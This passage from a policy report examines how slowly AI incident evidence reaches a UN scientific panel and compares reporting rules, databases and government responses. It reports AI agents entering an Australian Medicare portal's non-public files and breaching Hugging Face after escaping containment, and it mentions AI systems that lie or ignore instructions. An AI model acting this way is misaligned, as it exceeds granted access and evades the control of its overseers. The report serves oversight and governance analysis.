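Even a panel that could agree on a warning within a day would first have to know about the danger. The UN panel works from what others publish or choose to tell it. When its co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, Bengio explained how slowly evidence about AI arrives. The day before, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health portal, and the government did not hear about it for another 12 weeks.

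### Fourteen weeks from breach to public notice

The portal holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent reached "public and non-public files" (iTnews, *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access happened on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records and had notified officials after discovering the activity (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). Albanese thought the company had taken too long to notify them (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts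 rebuke from Albanese*).

The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident two days before Albanese spoke. By then OpenAI and Services Australia had both known for 11 days that another of the company's agents had entered a government system. The panel could have learned of this only if one of them had disclosed it.

| Event | Who learned of it, and when | Weeks after the event |
|---|---|---|
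| A team at OpenAI notices some of the agents' activity, late May | The public learns of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach, 21 July | About 7½ |
| The same | The public gets the full accounts, 26 August | About 13 |
| An agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | Services Australia, 10 September | 12 |
| The same | The public, 23 September | Almost 14 |

If the panel could write a brief in five days, it could have published on the Hugging Face incident on 26 July, eight weeks earlier than it did. That would still have been about eight weeks after OpenAI's team first noticed something. A five-day brief on the Medicare breach would have come out on 28 September, 102 days after the event, because the panel would have had nothing to write about for the first 97 days.

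Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Its headline counted four of them as new, so those four probably came out after the panel's brief. Any May or June case first published in mid-October came out at least 15 weeks after it happened. A panel looking for a pattern in the summer would have seen only one or two of well over a dozen incidents.

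Such a delay can include both the time a company takes to notice a problem and the time it then takes to tell anyone. It is unclear from OpenAI's account how much of the 12 weeks before it told Australia went to each. A duty to report can shorten only the time a company takes to tell others after it notices.

Outsiders can rarely detect a danger that the company has missed. Scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11 by sampling the open air, without needing any factory's permission. But the records of what an AI agent did in training are on the developer's computers, and outsiders see only what reaches their own systems. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion and disclosed it five days before OpenAI came forward, but Services Australia seems to have learned of its breach from OpenAI.

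### What the panel cannot ask for

The panel can ask to see a company's logs, test a model or question staff, but the company may refuse. METR and Redwood saw inside information about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave it to them, and OpenAI chose which week they would examine.

OpenAI also set the timetable for disclosure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, saying the company was still investigating. The report came 33 days later, and even then *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described what OpenAI still had not disclosed. Executives elsewhere in the industry had to ask publicly for details, so a panel of academics with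 no formal standing could hardly expect to get them sooner.

The Assembly also did not set up a way for the panel to receive confidential reports. The panel's right to "consult informally with external experts" would cover a phone call from a worried engineer. But the panel would then have to publish a claim that readers could not check, or withhold it until someone else published the evidence. The panel has announced no rules for protecting such sources or deciding how much weight to give them.

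### Legal duties to report

Legislators and regulators have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Two sets of rules from 2025 cover the developers of the most capable models.

| Rules, as first issued | Deadline after the company learns of the incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
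| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (September 2025) | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | A suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour reports, otherwise the state's Office of Emergency Services |

If OpenAI had recognised the Medicare breach on the day it happened, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 3 July, almost ten weeks before Services Australia learned of it. But neither set of rules clearly covers a breach like this. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, so an agent that reads files on a statistics portal probably falls outside it. The European code is broader, but it is voluntary, and the law behind it governs models that companies place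 on the European market. EconoTimes describes the agent as a research model, so the code may not have applied.

The reports also don't go to the UN panel. California exempts them from public-records requests and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. These summaries could improve the panel's annual report but would come far too late for an alert. The AI Office could consult the panel about a worrying pattern, though the Office's confidentiality obligations would probably limit what it could share.

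A shared international system would suit the panel better. Bengio called for one at the UN Security Council on 23 September, along with a common definition of an AI incident, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged fast, accurate systems for reporting incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share emerging threats. That day, Australians learned of a breach that OpenAI had taken 12 weeks to report. It is unclear whether Altman would count the panel's members among the experts.

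Bengio's proposal is a stronger version of the incident sharing that negotiators dropped from the UN's plans in 2025. But it would still depend on companies reporting honestly and on governments agreeing to pass the reports on.

### Public databases

The panel would not need permission to monitor a public database. The OECD's incident monitor had an entry on the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, four days after the company disclosed it. A second entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), followed on 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward. The monitor draws on news articles, so its entries appear soon after a story breaks but never before. The panel would also have to check the entries. For example, the second states that no customer data was stolen, but Recorded Future later reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

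Databases may be more useful for showing trends. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has UK government funding, collects reports of AI systems that escape users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The panel could issue a brief when reports double within a month, which would also answer the complaint that it picks its subjects arbitrarily.

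Part of the rise may be due to greater attention, though. The Hugging Face story broke in July, and people who had just read about it were more likely to notice and report odd behaviour by their own AI tools. A count of public reports also misses incidents that companies don't disclose, which in June included the Medicare breach. The Observatory asks AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents.

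### Members who work for AI companies

The four members who work for large American technology firms may be the panel's quickest way to learn what companies are seeing, or at least whom to call. None of the four is American, since the panel's two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, come from universities, according to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

Panel members who work for AI companies may not be able to tell their colleagues much. Employment contracts normally forbid staff to share unpublished incidents, and the Council on Foreign Relations article notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. Readers would also have reason to question a warning that relied on these members, since reporting a rival's failure would help their employer and reporting their own firm's failure would put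 their jobs at risk.

The UN General Assembly requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest when they are nominated and "on an ongoing basis", but does not say when a member must step aside. The panel could let industry members explain technical facts to the drafters but not help decide what to publish, at least when the brief concerns their employer or a direct competitor. Because a few companies dominate the field, this rule would exclude them from most urgent publication decisions, but the drafters could still draw on their knowledge. Ahmed is already questioning the panel's ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, so the panel would be wise to adopt such a rule before an incident.

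### The military exclusion

The panel could also learn of a danger it cannot write about, because its mandate excludes military AI. If an agent escaped from a defence ministry's test system, the panel could not report the escape, even if the cause was a training method that every civilian laboratory uses. It could wait for the same failure to appear in a civilian product, or describe the method without mentioning the event that made it urgent.

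The same restriction separates the panel from the Security Council, the part of the UN that deals with threats to peace. France justified taking AI to the Council by arguing that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University. Governments that want advice on these dangers will ask about military and civilian uses together, but the panel is allowed to advise only on the civilian ones.

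### Two days after the brief

No rule requires any government or UN office to reply to a brief. The Assembly encourages UN agencies to consider the panel's contributions, but only in their work on building countries' AI capacity.

The September brief nevertheless reached a large audience. In the General Assembly's debate that week, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. On 23 September, two days after publication, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Speakers included Bengio, Altman, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue.

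The brief probably did not cause this seemingly quick response. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting at ministerial level, and such a meeting takes longer than two days to arrange. The Center on International Cooperation describes the brief as part of the background to the meeting, alongside agents breaching government systems and growing calls, some from within the industry, to slow AI development. Leaders would have discussed AI that week without the brief, though it may have given them better facts.

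Bengio's speech also blurred the line between the panel and its co-chair. The brief doesn't estimate when a severe loss of control might happen, but two days later Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He also called for international agreements on AI that is safe by design, although the panel is not allowed to recommend policy. He is free to hold these views, and he published the text on his own website as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. But news reports introduced him as the panel's co-chair, and a diplomat could easily take "imminent" for the panel's finding. If the panel issues alerts, its co-chairs will need to say each time whether they are speaking for the panel or for themselves.

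The ministers agreed that AI brings risks but not on who should deal with them. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to make common rules within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments must ensure that AI companies are transparent. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls and wanted any dialogue to be between governments and by consensus, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language story for the state news agency Xinhua. Under Russia's approach, an alert from independent experts would have no official standing.

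### The American objections

The United States objected to the panel from the start. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member, and the other 72 countries did not vote. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it, according to the Associated Press. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

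The American position had not softened by the autumn. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction, as quoted in IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Security Council in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also opposed letting talks between countries "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

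Much of this opposition is to the UN governing AI, which the panel does not do. Its briefs are not binding and make no recommendations, so an American official could read one without conceding any authority to the UN. The objection about selection is harder to dismiss, since critics with different politics, such as Tucker and colleagues, also find the panel opaque. American officials may also see a warning as a first step towards the rules they oppose, especially if the co-chair who presents it calls for international agreements in the same week.

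OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the US government has the most power over them. Action on a warning about an American laboratory would therefore depend most on the United States, which voted against appointing the panel. China is open to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but so far this position has required little of it. The panel's only brief on an incident concerns an American company, and nobody knows how the Chinese government would react to one about a Chinese developer.

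### Governments that act without the panel

The US government was willing to discuss AI incidents directly with China. After a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September, four days after the brief, the two governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and that the Chinese statement gave little detail. There is no sign that the brief prompted the agreement.

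The channel could be much quicker than the panel because it connects the two governments with the most influence over leading AI developers and lets them discuss military systems and secret information. Other countries would have no right to know what they say there. Australia, whose portal an American company's agent entered, would still depend on the company or Washington to tell it. The panel's promise to inform every government at once matters most to such countries, but the panel can keep that promise only if someone informs it first.

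Australia's own response suggests that governments are more likely to act on a warning about their own systems. Services Australia received a specific report about its system, and within two weeks the prime minister had raised it publicly and investigations were under way. The panel's brief described a general danger that was not specific to any government. One case of each is thin evidence, but it fits the famine and CFC-11 warnings, which named a place or a banned product. An alert that named the kinds of system exposed and the authorities responsible for them would probably get more replies than one addressed to the whole world.

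Governments could also create a duty to reply to the panel's briefs. A modest version would require the home government of any company named in a brief to state publicly, within 30 days, what it knows and what it has done. Governments could propose this to the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, in 2027, who must consult them on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into the review that may decide the panel's future. The United States would probably refuse, and other governments might hesitate to accept a rule that applied mainly to them. Countries that host no large AI developer would have little to lose by supporting it.
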